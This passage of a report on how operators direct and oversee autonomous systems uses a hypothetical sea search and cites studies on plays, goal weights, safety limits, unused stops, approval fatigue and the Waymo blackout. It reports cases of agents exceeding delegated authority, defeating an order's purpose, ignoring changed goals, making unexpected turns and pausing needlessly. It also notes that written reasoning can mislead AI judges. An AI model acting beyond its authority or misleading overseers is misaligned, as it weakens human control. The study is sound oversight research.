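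Later researchers have adapted the colours. *Authoring and Operating Humanoid Behaviors On the Fly using Coactive Design Principles* (2023) applies them to a humanoid robot that approaches and opens a door, with red for functions that are missing or never work. *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) converts them to numbers, from 3 for green to 0 for red, and adds these up for each team member. The total can hide a team member's need for help. In the table above, A scores 2, 2, 1 and 3, a total of 8. An aircraft with four yellows would also score 8, but it could do the whole step unaided, if imperfectly, while A could not.

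The method depends on the analyst's list of capacities. An analyst who forgot that the operator might rule objects out would leave that row blank and find nothing missing. Choosing the remedy also takes invention, and Johnson and colleagues call that choice more of an art than a science.

### Plays

A play is a named, adjustable plan that an operator can call and the system carries out. The name comes from team sports, where a few words from the captain set several players moving. In the search, the operator might call a play named "cover gap" and give an area, a height and a finishing time. The system would then choose an aircraft, plan its tracks and send it. One call would send B over the water that C left unsearched, replacing separate orders about route, height and camera.

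Miller and colleagues built this idea into a system called Playbook, which grouped the common tasks of uncrewed vehicles into plays and gave the operator templates for them. In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* (2012), Clare, Cummings and colleagues accept that Playbook worked in an experiment, but they suspect that choosing from predetermined plays is too limiting when a mission is complex and uncertain.

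Play calling has since become a way of directing mixed groups of crewed and uncrewed aircraft. TECUMSA, an interface developed over three years, lets one air mission commander direct such a group by calling plays, while automation takes over the continuous control that would otherwise need a pilot. Fifteen Army aviators used it in two evaluations, each flying several hours of simulated air assaults that included reconnaissance, surveillance and neutralising threats. The approach is credible for military aviation because the users were experienced and the task was demanding, but only a comparison could show whether plays work better than other means of direction.

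A play saves effort because its designer has made most of the decisions in advance, but those decisions may not suit the situation. If half of the gap lies inside the closed area, "cover gap" needs a way to exclude that half. Without one, the operator must either run a play that does the wrong thing or give a series of detailed orders when time is shortest. Plays can often fit badly even in a rehearsed task. The hose script was a simple play, yet half the scripts needed some intervention, and about one in six failed anyway.

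Calvert's system lets operators edit a plan while it is loaded on the robot. A behaviour such as opening a door is a tree of small actions, conditions and fallbacks, and the operator can change any of them, preview the motion and try again. An expert operator built a new door behaviour from scratch and reached its first fully autonomous success in under two hours of active work. Adapting or combining existing behaviours took minutes or hours. The results can be dependable. One robot opened a door 32 times in a row, and another approached and opened a pull door 12 times in a row.

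Such a system gives very fine control over what a play contains, but changes take time and expert effort. That suits a robot that will open the same kind of door for months. In a search for people in cold water, the operator can only use what someone has prepared beforehand and make adjustments that take a few seconds.

### Goal weights

Instead of choosing a plan, an operator can change how the software chooses one. An automated planner compares possible plans by means of an objective function, a formula that gives each plan a score. In a simple form, the score is

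score = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + wₙqₙ

where each q measures how well the plan does on one goal and each w is the weight of that goal. Designers normally fix the weights. If the operator can set them, the same planner will produce different plans as priorities change.

For example, a wide plan for the search might score 0.9 for area covered and 0.3 for objects inspected, while a close plan scores 0.6 and 0.8. Selected goals have a weight of 1 and unselected goals 0.05. If the operator selects only area, the wide plan wins by 0.915 to 0.64. If the operator selects only inspection, the close plan wins by 0.83 to 0.345. If the operator selects both, the close plan wins by 1.4 to 1.2, which an operator who mainly cares about area may not expect.

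Clare and colleagues used these two weights in an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Each participant supervised two uncrewed aircraft, a boat and an armed aircraft in a simulated search for ten hidden targets. The vehicles divided the tasks among themselves through a kind of auction, each bidding according to how much a task would improve its own plan's score. Participants could create search tasks and accept, reject or modify schedules, but could not give orders to individual vehicles. The weights were therefore one of the few ways to influence the vehicles' choices.

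Thirty people took part, in three groups of ten. The first group had a planner with fixed weights. The second could select one of five goals at a time: covering area, doing the operator's search tasks, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets or saving fuel. The third could select any combination of the five. Everyone flew two 20-minute missions, one with constant instructions and one with instructions that changed every five minutes.

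The groups did not differ significantly in area searched, targets found and tracked, or hostile targets destroyed. People who could combine goals rated their own performance and confidence higher than the other two groups did, but they were no more satisfied with the plans themselves. They were also more accurate than the fixed-weight group at updating the identity of unknown targets, and at some points they answered messages faster, which suggests they had attention to spare.

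The researchers also report that combining goals led to fewer interventions. People who could combine goals changed their selection 12.4 times per mission on average, compared with 28.3 for those who could select only one goal at a time. This shows that a more expressive control needs less adjustment than a more limited one. It gives no reason to think that adjustable weights save work compared with fixed ones, because the fixed-weight group had nothing to change.

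The one-goal interface also had an advantage, as its users found more targets in the first five minutes of the changing mission, when finding targets was the top priority. But three of them destroyed hostile targets while the instructions forbade it, and nobody in the other groups did. Clare and colleagues attribute these violations to the extra interaction the interface required. With so few people, chance could plausibly explain the result too. If the interface made no difference, three violators distributed at random among the groups would all be in the same group about 9% of the time.

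There are several possible reasons why people who could steer the planner towards their goals performed no better. Groups of ten may be too small to reveal a modest improvement, or the fixed weights may already have suited the mission. The measure of performance may also be at fault, and an earlier study that Clare and colleagues discuss gives some support to this. Six people planned missions for several aircraft and were told to maximise the value of their targets and minimise time. By those two measures, the best plans came from an interface that did not let them change the weights. They later said that they had also considered risk and other factors. Their plans scored worse partly because they served aims that the score did not measure. Judging directability only by a designer's score will miss this benefit.

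Better results can also come from changes in the people. In the MIT experiment, all three groups found more targets when the instructions kept changing, and the researchers could not tell whether the new instructions guided people or reminded them of their goals. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, recommends that evaluations of human-robot teams identify gains that come from changes in human behaviour. Setting weights makes people think about what they want, which may explain some of the improved awareness.

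Like Schneider's rankings, weights also don't let an operator make an exception for one yacht, and they cover only the goals that a designer has included. One participant complained that the planner left tasks unassigned while some vehicles seemed idle, and another worked around the planner by tricking it.

### Limits

Operators can also direct a system by setting boundaries and leaving it free to act within them. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent example, the US Air Force Research Laboratory's STARS project. STARS developed software for satellites that fly around another satellite to inspect it. A neural network, trained by trial and error in simulation, proposes each movement. A separate program called run time assurance checks the proposal against safety limits and alters it if necessary.

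The check uses a set of measurements, each defined so that it stays at zero or above while the system is safe. For B, one measurement h could be the distance in metres to the closed area. Because B cannot stop instantly, the program limits how quickly h may shrink, and the limit gets stricter as h gets smaller. Suppose h may fall by no more than a tenth of its value per second. At 400 metres, B may approach at up to 40 metres per second, so its cruising speed of 20 is unaffected. The rule starts to restrict B's approach at 200 metres. At 50 metres, B may approach at only 5 metres per second, which for a winged aircraft means turning to fly almost parallel to the boundary.

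When an aircraft's proposed movement breaks such a rule, the program can pick the closest permitted movement by minimising ‖u − u_proposed‖² over all movements u that satisfy every limit. Another version switches to a proven backup manoeuvre, which is simpler but interrupts the task more.

The prototype interface lets the operator rank the limits, change their values and turn some of them off. These limits cover such things as distance from other satellites, speed, temperature, battery charge and fuel. The operator has less control over the neural network. They can choose a pretrained network, perhaps one that saves fuel or one that works more aggressively, and they can send scripted commands that override it altogether. Between these two options, they have few ways to direct particular actions as they happen.

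The researchers had also hoped to let operators adjust the goal weights. They trained a network that could follow a range of weightings, and in simulation it used much less fuel than the baseline while still inspecting well, but the technique was not mature enough for the interface. Hobbs and colleagues left operator studies for later, so the project shows what can technically be adjusted, but the benefit to operators remains untested.

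Limits are better at preventing unwanted actions than at getting a system to take a useful one. An operator who could only set limits would have to send B to the unsearched water by forbidding every alternative, one by one, which is slow and may have side effects.

Operators should be able to relax only the limits they have the authority to change. McDermott and colleagues require that automation never prevent operators from exceeding normal operating limits when they judge it necessary. This is sensible for a minimum battery reserve, which an operator might decide to use up to stay with a swimmer, but it would be wrong for the closed airspace, which the operator has no right to open. A designer should decide who may change each limit before building the switches.

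### Why learned controllers are harder to direct

A conventional planner's code has separate numbers for things like minimum height or the weight given to fuel, and a designer can connect any of them to a slider. A neural network has millions of numbers, and usually none of them represents height or fuel alone. To make the network adjustable, the designer has to decide before training what operators will want to change, supply that as an input and train the network across the whole range. Operators can then change only what the designer anticipated. The STARS network with adjustable weights was an attempt at this approach, and the choice among pretrained networks was the fallback.

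Another difficulty is that neural networks may respect a constraint during training but violate it in an unfamiliar situation, according to *Computing on the Fly* (Butler, Stewart and colleagues, 2026), which reports the conclusions of a workshop of 47 experts on civilian drones. The report adds that engineers increasingly build drones around AI services whose inner workings they cannot inspect, which makes failures hard to reason about. An operator may therefore have a command that is unreliable in the unusual conditions that prompted its use.

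An outer layer of limits partly solves this, because it checks the output whatever the network does. But STARS found that networks trained alongside the safety program came to depend on it in risky situations, unless the training also penalised them each time it stepped in. Relaxing a limit on a dependent network may therefore change its behaviour more than an operator would expect from the new limit alone.

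Mathematical proof can help with small networks. The STARS team and Stanford researchers proved that a network for docking in two dimensions would always reach its target from anywhere in a bounded region and would never hit it too fast. Hobbs and colleagues consider this close to the limit of current methods, because the network had few inputs and outputs and the physics was simple.

Learning could also reduce the need for direction. Hobbs and colleagues cite an experiment in which software agents that recognised a human partner's role, and noticed when it changed, did better than agents that kept one role or switched at random. *Physical AI* describes a system called Chaski that schedules a robot's actions around its human partner's progress and idle time. Such systems respond to what people do without needing a command. But the STARS team, like Miller, preferred explicit controls to inferred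 intent. An operator can inspect and correct a setting, but may notice a wrong guess only from the system's behaviour.

Language interfaces change how operators can direct a system. Calvert gives asking a robot to clean a room or fetch an object as an example of highly expressive direction. Speech also takes little effort and lets an operator state a reason along with an order.

How much an instruction can achieve depends on which parts of the system it can change. If a language model only translates speech into the commands already on the console, the operator gains speed and convenience but no new powers. "Ignore the yacht" will still fail if the system has no way to mark an object as ignored. If the model can edit the plan or the list of known objects, the operator can change much more. A learned controller that turns words directly into movement allows a still wider range of changes,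 but its response again depends on what it was trained on.

Speech is also less exact than a slider. "Stay well clear of the helicopter" could mean 300 metres or two kilometres, and the operator may not find out which until the aircraft turns. A good interface would turn the sentence into a specific setting and display it before acting. For "leave the yacht alone", it might show a ring around the yacht that moves with it, labelled with the three aircraft, the distance they will keep and the time the order expires.

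## Missed opportunities: authority that goes unused

Authority can go unused because an operator doesn't give a suitable command that is available, or because an aircraft waits when it already has permission to act. These problems need different remedies. If B leaves C's water unsearched because its software is waiting for an assignment, someone needs to change the software. If the operator meant to send B but forgot, a reminder may be enough.

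Two other situations can look the same on a map. In the closed eastern end, there is no authority to leave unused. The operator may also see the gap but keep B where it is because the boat is more likely to be in B's own strip. This is deliberate restraint, not a missed opportunity, even if the choice later proves wrong.

An aircraft can miss an opportunity even when it follows a sensible rule for holding back, because only the operator's intent counts. If aircraft A skips an object because its software rates it as a probable fishing float, but the operator would have wanted a closer look, A has missed an opportunity.

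### Unused stops and absent stops

Stopping a system is only one thing an operator may want to do, but it is among the easiest to count. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) studied 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently coded every incident under fixed instructions, and Perez resolved their disagreements by a procedure settled in advance. After Perez excluded incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, 1,213 remained.

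For each incident, the coders recorded what had stopped the system, if anything. They then judged whether a stop was available and used, available but not used, possible but absent, or impossible even in principle. A stop counted as available if somebody could have pressed a switch or invoked a legal power. If a stop was possible but absent, the coders also recorded whether what was missing was a technology or the legal or institutional authority to use an existing one.

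| What happened | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Someone or something stopped the system | 241 |
| A stop was available, but nobody used it | 340 |
| A stop was possible, but authority was missing | 506 |
| A stop was possible, but technology was missing | 126 |
| No stop was possible even in principle | 0 |

The 340 unused stops, 28% of the total, are the closest to missed opportunities. In the 506 cases where nobody held authority, better-trained or more attentive operators would not have helped.

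Authority was the missing element in 80% of the absent stops overall, but in only 20% of those involving physical harm (13 of 64) and 14% of those involving agentic systems (5 of 35). Perez calls a system agentic if it pursues an objective over several steps and acts on the world with little supervision, as a self-driving car does. In one case, a security robot ran into a small child in a shopping mall. The mall had the authority to stop its robot, and withdrew its robots within days, but it had no mechanism to detect the child in time. A collision is over in seconds, before anyone can use a legal power, whereas a faked video can circulate for weeks on a platform that could remove it at any time if someone had the authority to require it.

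The coding rules account for part of this contrast. Perez coded harms from AI-generated content on platforms as gaps in authority, although reliably screening such content before publication is not technically feasible either. Giving that limitation more weight would move many of the 506 into the technology row. "Physical harm" is also broader than it sounds, because 18 of the 51 technology gaps in that group involved chatbots and similar systems, mostly in cases of self-harm or bad medical advice. Perez did not plan this breakdown in advance, and 35 agentic incidents is a small sample.

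It is hard to tell an unused stop from an absent one. COMPAS, an algorithm that some American courts consult on bail and sentencing, stayed in use after critics had documented its inaccuracy and racial skew. Perez codes this as missing authority because no institution existed to suspend it. But Wisconsin's Supreme Court heard a challenge and allowed its use, so one could argue that the court had a stop available and declined to use it. In a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the cameras did not distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. Perez codes the missing hazard detection as a technology gap, but the driver also had a brake pedal. Before Perez resolved the disagreements, the two models' codes for this part matched in only about 60% of incidents.

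### No command for the wanted action

Suppose A carries a bright strobe for landing. The operator wants A to switch it on above a swimmer so that the lifeboat crew can find the place. A has the equipment to do this and no rule forbids it, but only the landing software can turn the strobe on, and the shore station has no switch for it. The operator has no command to try, so the log will contain nothing unusual.

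A command to stop a software agent may cover only part of its activity. One company may supply the model, another the computers it runs on and a third the tools it uses. Perez points out that stopping the activity at one of these companies may leave it running at another. A customer can therefore have the authority to end a whole task but be able to stop only part of it.

### Not knowing what the system can do

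A recent update lets B follow a drifting object by itself. The operator trained on the older version, so B keeps flying fixed lines while a piece of wreckage that might lead to the boat drifts away.

People can overlook even a simple command. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston and his clothing caught in the steps. Perez recounts that riders passed the man for more than twenty minutes and nobody pressed the marked stop button, which anyone may press without permission. The man died ten days later. Two riders pulled at him briefly before moving on, so they had noticed him and wanted to help. They may not have known about the button or may not have thought of it.

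Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how long Claude Code, the company's agent for writing and running computer programs, worked before it finished, asked a question or the user interrupted it. The median was about 45 seconds and barely changed. The longest stretches, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. This growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests to Anthropic that the models could already handle more autonomy than users gave them. It calls this difference a "deployment overhang".

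Working time is a rough measure of autonomy, since it also depends on the speed of the model, the difficulty of the tasks and the mix of users. The longest stretches of work became somewhat shorter after mid-January as the number of users doubled. An overhang means that the agent's ability exceeds the authority its user has delegated, which is not a missed opportunity if the user wants to supervise the task closely.

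People who know more about a task get more from each instruction. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions, in which Claude rated the user's grasp of the task on a five-point scale. The agent typically took five actions per instruction from a novice and twelve from an expert. Much of this gap disappears after controlling for the kind and value of the work, the user's occupation, the month and the model. Each step up the scale then adds about 9% more actions, which compounds to 41% from novice to expert, compared with 140% before these controls.

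### Attention elsewhere

B reaches the end of its strip and circles for six minutes while the operator is on the radio to the lifeboat. The operator knows the right command and would give it as soon as they looked at the screen.

Attention matters most when a system fails without a warning. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) put 24 people in a driving simulator with a virtual-reality headset. The participants had a steering wheel, but their speed was fixed at 50 kilometres per hour. Along 1.4 kilometres of rural road, they had to overtake slower traffic while other vehicles came towards them. Each person drove once manually and eight times with automation. In every automated drive, the car steered into a motorcycle's path as if it had not detected the motorcycle, and only the driver could prevent a collision.

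In four of these drives, the driver and the automation shared control, both applying force to the wheel at the same time. In the other four, they traded control. A firm enough push on the wheel gave the driver full control, and the automation gradually took over again once the driver had relaxed for more than a second.

With shared control, drivers reacted sooner, by about 1.3 standard deviations, and kept more time before a possible collision, by about a third of a standard deviation. They intervened more often but with less force. People who are already steering a little seem readier to increase their steering than people who have not been steering.

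With shared control, George and colleagues counted a driver as reacting when the driver's force began to oppose the automation's. With traded control, they counted the reaction when control changed hands. This difference in definition could explain part of the large difference in reaction time. The time left before a collision doesn't depend on either definition, and it favored the same mode. The drivers also knew that the automation might fail, and it failed in every automated drive, so people facing a rare failure on a real road would probably react more slowly.

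Drivers who reacted later tended to report more control over the car, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. An operator's feeling of control is therefore a poor guide to whether that operator stepped in on time. George and colleagues suggest that a late reaction needs a bigger correction, which makes drivers feel more in charge. Complacency does not fit the comparison between modes, because shared control produced both faster reactions and higher ratings of control.

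Asking a person to approve each action does not guarantee attention either. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone is weak evidence of inattention. Anthropic therefore had a research company hire 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The testers may have been careless because they were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing manual approval with an automatic check. Even so, an operator who has approved fifty descents in a row is unlikely to examine the next one closely.

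### Waiting on purpose

Some operators hold back because they expect the system to recover. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to supervise a simulated robot exploring tunnels. Eleven were novices, eleven had some background in robotics or AI, and five were experienced. Participants all watched the same four recorded missions, each with a planned failure such as getting stuck in a narrow tunnel. They could intervene once per mission by giving the robot a point to drive to, which ended the recording. The researchers then continued the simulation from the moment of intervention to see how much more of the tunnel the robot explored.

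Novices intervened earliest. The more expert groups waited until closer to the planned failure, and one experienced participant said the robot needed time to explore by itself. Waiting seems to have helped, since the robot explored more after these groups intervened than it did when left alone, whereas novices' interventions made no significant difference. Novices were still the most confident, rating themselves an average of 7.0 out of 10, against 6.8 for the experienced group and 4.2 for the intermediate group, though only 19 people answered that question.

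In one mission, people could easily miss a chance to correct the robot. Late in the run, it reached a junction and took a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a shorter, unexplored one. It was still moving, so nothing looked wrong. Only a few people noticed and corrected it, and on average the robot did better alone than with human help. But anyone who had intervened earlier in that mission never saw the junction, so those who didn't correct the robot were not necessarily inattentive.

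The experiment is small and has especially few experienced participants. The analysis also appears to treat the 108 interventions as if each came from a different person, which would make the differences between groups look more certain than they are.

Most participants, and novices in particular, said they would prefer the robot to ask for help. Asking would work in a narrow tunnel, where the robot can detect that it has stopped making progress. It would not have worked at the junction, because the robot had no sign that it was making a mistake.

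### Low trust

B offers to search the water that C left. The operator declines because B misestimated its remaining battery on an earlier flight, although engineers have since fixed the fault. This is a missed opportunity, because the operator wants the water searched and B could do it. Human-factors researchers call such neglect of useful automation "disuse". If the fault were still there, declining would be prudent.

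People seem to grant more authority as they get used to a system. Anthropic found that newer users of Claude Code let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of the agent's turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. They had apparently moved from checking every action beforehand to watching and stepping in.

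Growing trust is only one possible reason. Claude Code asked for approval by default, and some new users may not have changed the setting. People who trusted the agent from the start may also be more likely to reach 750 sessions.

A system given more authority won't necessarily use it. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. In a sample of its stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches 35% of the time and sought approval or confirmation 11% of the time. Anthropic considers such pauses a useful safeguard but accepts that some may be unnecessary. A pause is a missed opportunity if the user would have been happy for the agent to carry on.

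### Confirmation that comes too late

Suppose A needs the operator's approval before it descends, and keeps flying at 20 metres per second while it waits. If the operator takes 90 seconds to give it, A will be 1.8 kilometres past the object.

In San Francisco, the same kind of delay affected a whole fleet. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to roughly 30% of the city and knocked out traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, so they were allowed and able to proceed, but they sometimes request confirmation first. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

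In March 2026, SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, summarised a public hearing about the blackout. More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve vehicles by hand at least 63 times. An ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. Neither account gives the share of stalls caused by cars waiting for confirmation. Waymo declined to tell the hearing its ratio of remote operators to cars.

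A procedure that handles small outages can fail in a large blackout, because the whole fleet sends the same request at once instead of one car at a time. Suppose a remote team can answer 20 requests a minute. At 15 requests a minute, waits are short. If a blackout raises the rate to 50, the queue grows by 30 every minute. After 20 minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and the newest request will take half an hour to reach the front. Doubling the team would slow the growth to 10 a minute but would not stop it.

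The order in which the cars get answers also matters. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society observed that some of the stranded taxis were blocking others. Clearing them might mean freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance handles each car separately. A car that gets its confirmation while stuck behind one still waiting for its own cannot use it.

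Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller outages. After the blackout, the company began giving its cars information about regional power failures so that they could cross more decisively. One such message can make separate requests from hundreds of cars unnecessary. But fewer checks also mean fewer chances to catch a bad crossing, so a designer has to decide when a check is worthwhile.

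### How to tell that an opportunity was missed

A missed opportunity often leaves no trace, so an investigator has to reconstruct what could have happened. Suppose B has 40 minutes of battery left. It needs 12 minutes to get home and 5 in reserve, and searching the gap would take 18, so the operator has 5 minutes left to send it. An investigator can work out this window from the battery level, position and permissions in the flight log, but can't tell from the log whether the operator wanted B to go.

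When B is idle and could reach unsearched water, the shore station could show the operator a prompt with two buttons, "send B" and "not now". Pressing "not now" would record deliberate restraint, and no response before the window closed would suggest that the operator had missed the prompt. Each prompt takes some attention, however, and the approval figures from Claude Code suggest that operators would soon press one of the buttons out of habit.

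Experimenters can avoid much of this uncertainty by creating the opportunity themselves. Anthropic's testers, George's drivers and Jiang's supervisors all faced a situation in which the researchers already knew what a good response would be. The researchers also know how many opportunities there were, so they can calculate a rate, but their results cover only opportunities that somebody thought of in advance. Jiang and colleagues could also compare the same mission with and without the intervention, but they scored missions by the area explored, and an operator may care about other things too.

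Outside the laboratory, the outcome tends to bias the judgment. Reports of harm will mostly leave out the stops that prevented it, as Perez acknowledges, and also the delays that did no damage. If rescuers later find the crew in the water that C left, people will say that the operator should have sent B. If they find the crew somewhere else, probably nobody will mention it, although the operator had the same information and the same five minutes in both cases.

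## Violations: systems that act against intent

A violation usually leaves a record in the log because the asset did something, whereas a missed opportunity may leave none. But the operator can seldom tell from the record why the asset acted as it did. If B leaves its strip, it may have disobeyed an order, followed a badly worded one, developed a fault or found a better place to look. The operator should respond differently to each.

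### Four kinds of violation

| Kind | In the search | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking an explicit order | The operator tells A to stay above 60 metres near the fishing boats. A drops to 40 for a sharper picture. | Whether the order reached A and covered this case |
| Keeping to an order but defeating its purpose | The operator tells B to finish its strip before dusk. B flies so fast that its pictures blur. | Why the operator gave the order |
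| Exceeding delegated authority | B sends A to another strip, although the operator lets B choose only its own tracks. | Which decisions the operator handed over |
| Continuing after intent has changed | The lifeboat crew identifies some wreckage as old fishing gear. B goes on circling it. | When the operator's intent changed, and when B received the news |

A broken order is the easiest violation to recognise, since the log should contain both the order and the action. When an asset follows an order but defeats its purpose, the log shows no fault. For example, if asset B was ordered to search a strip before dusk, the log shows that it finished on time. Only someone who knows why the operator wanted the strip searched can see that anything went wrong.

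Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, describe a similar problem in business software. A company may let an agent issue refunds up to a set amount. Any refund below that limit passes the access check, but the check cannot tell whether this refund needed a manager's approval or fell in a period when the company had suspended refunds. If R(a) is the result of the access check on an action a, and I is the set of actions the owner would accept, the failure occurs when

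R(a) = valid and a ∉ I

Kaul and colleagues propose a program that checks each action before the agent takes it, using the authority the owner delegated, rules the owner has written and signed, and a description of what the action would change on the site concerned. The program applies the strictest of the three resulting verdicts, so a manager's approval cannot authorize a refund above the limit. The weakness is that the owner's rules cover only what the owner thought of, while the set I covers every possible action. An operator who did not foresee blurred pictures, for example, would not have written a rule about flying speed.

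An asset can exceed its authority without breaking any order, because its tools may let it do more than anyone meant to allow. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an invented system that moves military units around. The system proposes to transfer a maintenance unit between support areas and to reassign the unit that screens the main force, one hour before that force goes into action. The second proposal would leave the main force exposed when it is most vulnerable, but a tester who tried only the first might assume that both are acceptable, because both are unit reassignments. The system's tools allow both, whatever the commander has authorized. In the same way, B can redirect A because its radio can send A a command.

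A program can block such actions just before they happen if someone has listed the kinds that need approval. It can easily check a rule like "B may not command other aircraft," but "B must make good use of the daylight" is too vague for it to enforce. This remedy is therefore better at keeping a system within its authority than at making sure it serves the purpose of an order.

If B keeps circling the fishing gear after receiving the news, the fault lies in how B adapts, not in a slow message. Richard and colleagues cite 2025 tests in which software agents completed many of their tasks but coped badly when the user changed the goal partway through. Some took a long time to adjust or repeated much of their work. A high success rate on fixed tasks is therefore weak evidence that an agent will adapt well when the goal changes.

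One event can be more than one kind of violation. If the operator explicitly orders B to leave the fishing gear and B receives the order but stays, B has both broken an order and continued after the change.

### Malfunctions and good surprises

A malfunction is a departure from how a system is designed to work, while a violation is a departure from what the operator wants. If B's rudder jams and the aircraft drifts into the closed area, B has malfunctioned but has not chosen an action, so it needs repair rather than a clearer order. If a fault in B's map puts the boundary 500 metres too far east, B may choose a route through the closed area, which is both a malfunction and a violation. If B hurries along its strip and takes blurred pictures while every part works as designed, that is a violation without a malfunction.

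A tester can separate these causes by giving a sound copy of the aircraft the same instructions in the same conditions. If the copy does the same thing, the cause lies in the design or the instructions. If it does something else, the original may have a fault. One repeat may be enough for conventional software, but software that learned its behaviour from data can act differently on different runs, so a tester would need many repeats to know what is normal for it.

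An unexpected action can also be the right way to serve the operator's existing goal. Suppose fog covers the northern half of B's strip, and B moves to clear water and plans to return later. The operator sees an aircraft leaving its assigned area, but would approve after learning about the fog.

### An aircraft's inappropriate turn

In *A Rulebook for Surprises*, US Air Force test pilot Greg Search (2026) describes a real surprise. Search was the first Air Force pilot to operate a Collaborative Combat Aircraft, an uncrewed jet meant to work alongside crewed fighters. During flight tests in autumn 2025, Search could hand control to the jet's autonomy software with one keystroke, and stood by to take it back.

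The first time this software flew one of the aircraft, its task was to hold a set altitude and airspeed and work out which way to turn to stay inside an area on a map. This would have been easy for a human pilot or an ordinary autopilot, but the aircraft made what Search calls an inappropriate turn. Search intervened and sent it to a heading the team had planned beforehand, which made it less likely to turn unexpectedly again and perhaps collide with another aircraft.

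The account does not specify the kind of violation. If the jet was about to leave the area, it was about to break an explicit instruction. If the turn would have kept it inside by an odd route, it followed the instruction but went against the team's wish for predictable flying. A software fault is also possible. Search could intervene without knowing which of these was true.

The turn is part of a larger argument that operators should "expect surprises and judge them on their merits". Pilots have traditionally assumed that unexpected behaviour is a malfunction, which makes sense when software follows fixed rules. Search argues that the value of autonomous agents lies partly in finding solutions that people would not think of. If one corner of a patrol area became unavailable, a human pilot would adjust the route slightly, whereas an agent might cut the corner to cover more ground. An operator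 who stops every such surprise loses the benefit of autonomy and is left with an expensive remote-controlled drone.

Search accepts that a manual needs to be more specific than that. The proposed manual would rate each task by its difficulty for the agent, which may differ from its difficulty for a person. An agent trained to support ground troops over a rectangular area might handle a strike mission over another rectangle more easily than troop support over an irregular shape. Simulators would help estimate how reliably the agent performs each task, and the manual would also account for how much attention the operator can spare.

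This is a good argument against treating surprise as proof of error, but a weaker one for giving the agent the benefit of the doubt, because that depends on how often its surprises turn out well. Search describes one surprise from a real flight, which turned out badly, and its good surprises are hypothetical. Simulator records could supply the rate of good surprises, provided that the simulated sensors and conditions resemble the real ones. Search also points out that an agent with ten thousand years of perfect training data would still make mistakes if its latest update contained a bug.

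### When there is no time to judge

To judge an unexpected action on its merits, an operator has to notice it, find out the reason for it and decide whether that reason is good. Suppose B turns towards the crewed helicopter when they are 1,600 metres apart and closing at 80 metres per second, so that they could collide in 20 seconds. If the operator takes 5 seconds to notice and 15 to check B's explanation against the map, no time remains to send a command. An operator who presses "hold" on noticing the turn, without checking the explanation, could do so after 7 seconds, with more than a kilometre between the aircraft.

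Search's intervention was closer to pressing "hold". The team had already chosen a safe heading, so Search only had to decide that the turn looked wrong, without working out a better one.

Supervisors may also need more time than they expect. Richard and colleagues cite human-factors research in which people monitoring automation noticed failures later than people doing the task themselves, and then needed time to work out what was happening.

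The problem gets worse when the operator has another job. Search describes a hypothetical fighter pilot who is flying at top speed to intercept an enemy and has enough attention to give an accompanying drone one command every five minutes. At 250 metres per second, the drone would travel 75 kilometres between commands. Search would rate the drone's task as harder in these conditions. That rating helps a commander decide before take-off whether to send the drone, but it doesn't help the pilot decide what to do when the drone does something unexpected.

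Operators need to decide in advance which surprises to stop at once and which to allow. In the sea search, they could stop any unexplained turn towards the helicopter but let B search its strip in an odd order, where a mistake would waste only a few minutes. If the operator may be too busy to send even a stop command, the aircraft needs an automatic limit instead. These rules will stop some good actions, and whether that is acceptable depends on how much each error would harm the mission. The team can judge the stopped actions after landing and allow the good ones next time.

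### Initiative or insubordination

Even with plenty of time, an operator may not be able to tell a sound decision from a bad one by watching. Richard and colleagues illustrate this with an invented scenario, "Initiative or insubordination". A system sets priorities for military units at several levels of command and reorders those priorities as events unfold. It might do so because new intelligence has arrived or because it has misread what the commander wants, and the commander sees the same new list in both cases. Units lower down then receive new tasks based on the list, so a misreading can spread through the whole force while looking like an ordinary change of plan.

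The same confusion could arise at sea. The operator has told the aircraft to search the most likely areas first, and A and B both leave their strips and head south. A new measurement of the current may have moved the missing boat's likely position south. Or the software may have taken "most likely areas" to mean the places with the most floating objects, and there are dozens of fishing floats to the south. The aircraft would fly the same tracks in either case.

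One remedy is to have the software give reasons for its actions. A message such as "current has changed, likely position now two kilometres south" gives the operator something to check. But a written explanation may not reflect what caused the action, and it can have too much influence on whoever reads it. Richard and colleagues cite tests in which AI models judged the conduct of other agents. Changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised the judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%.

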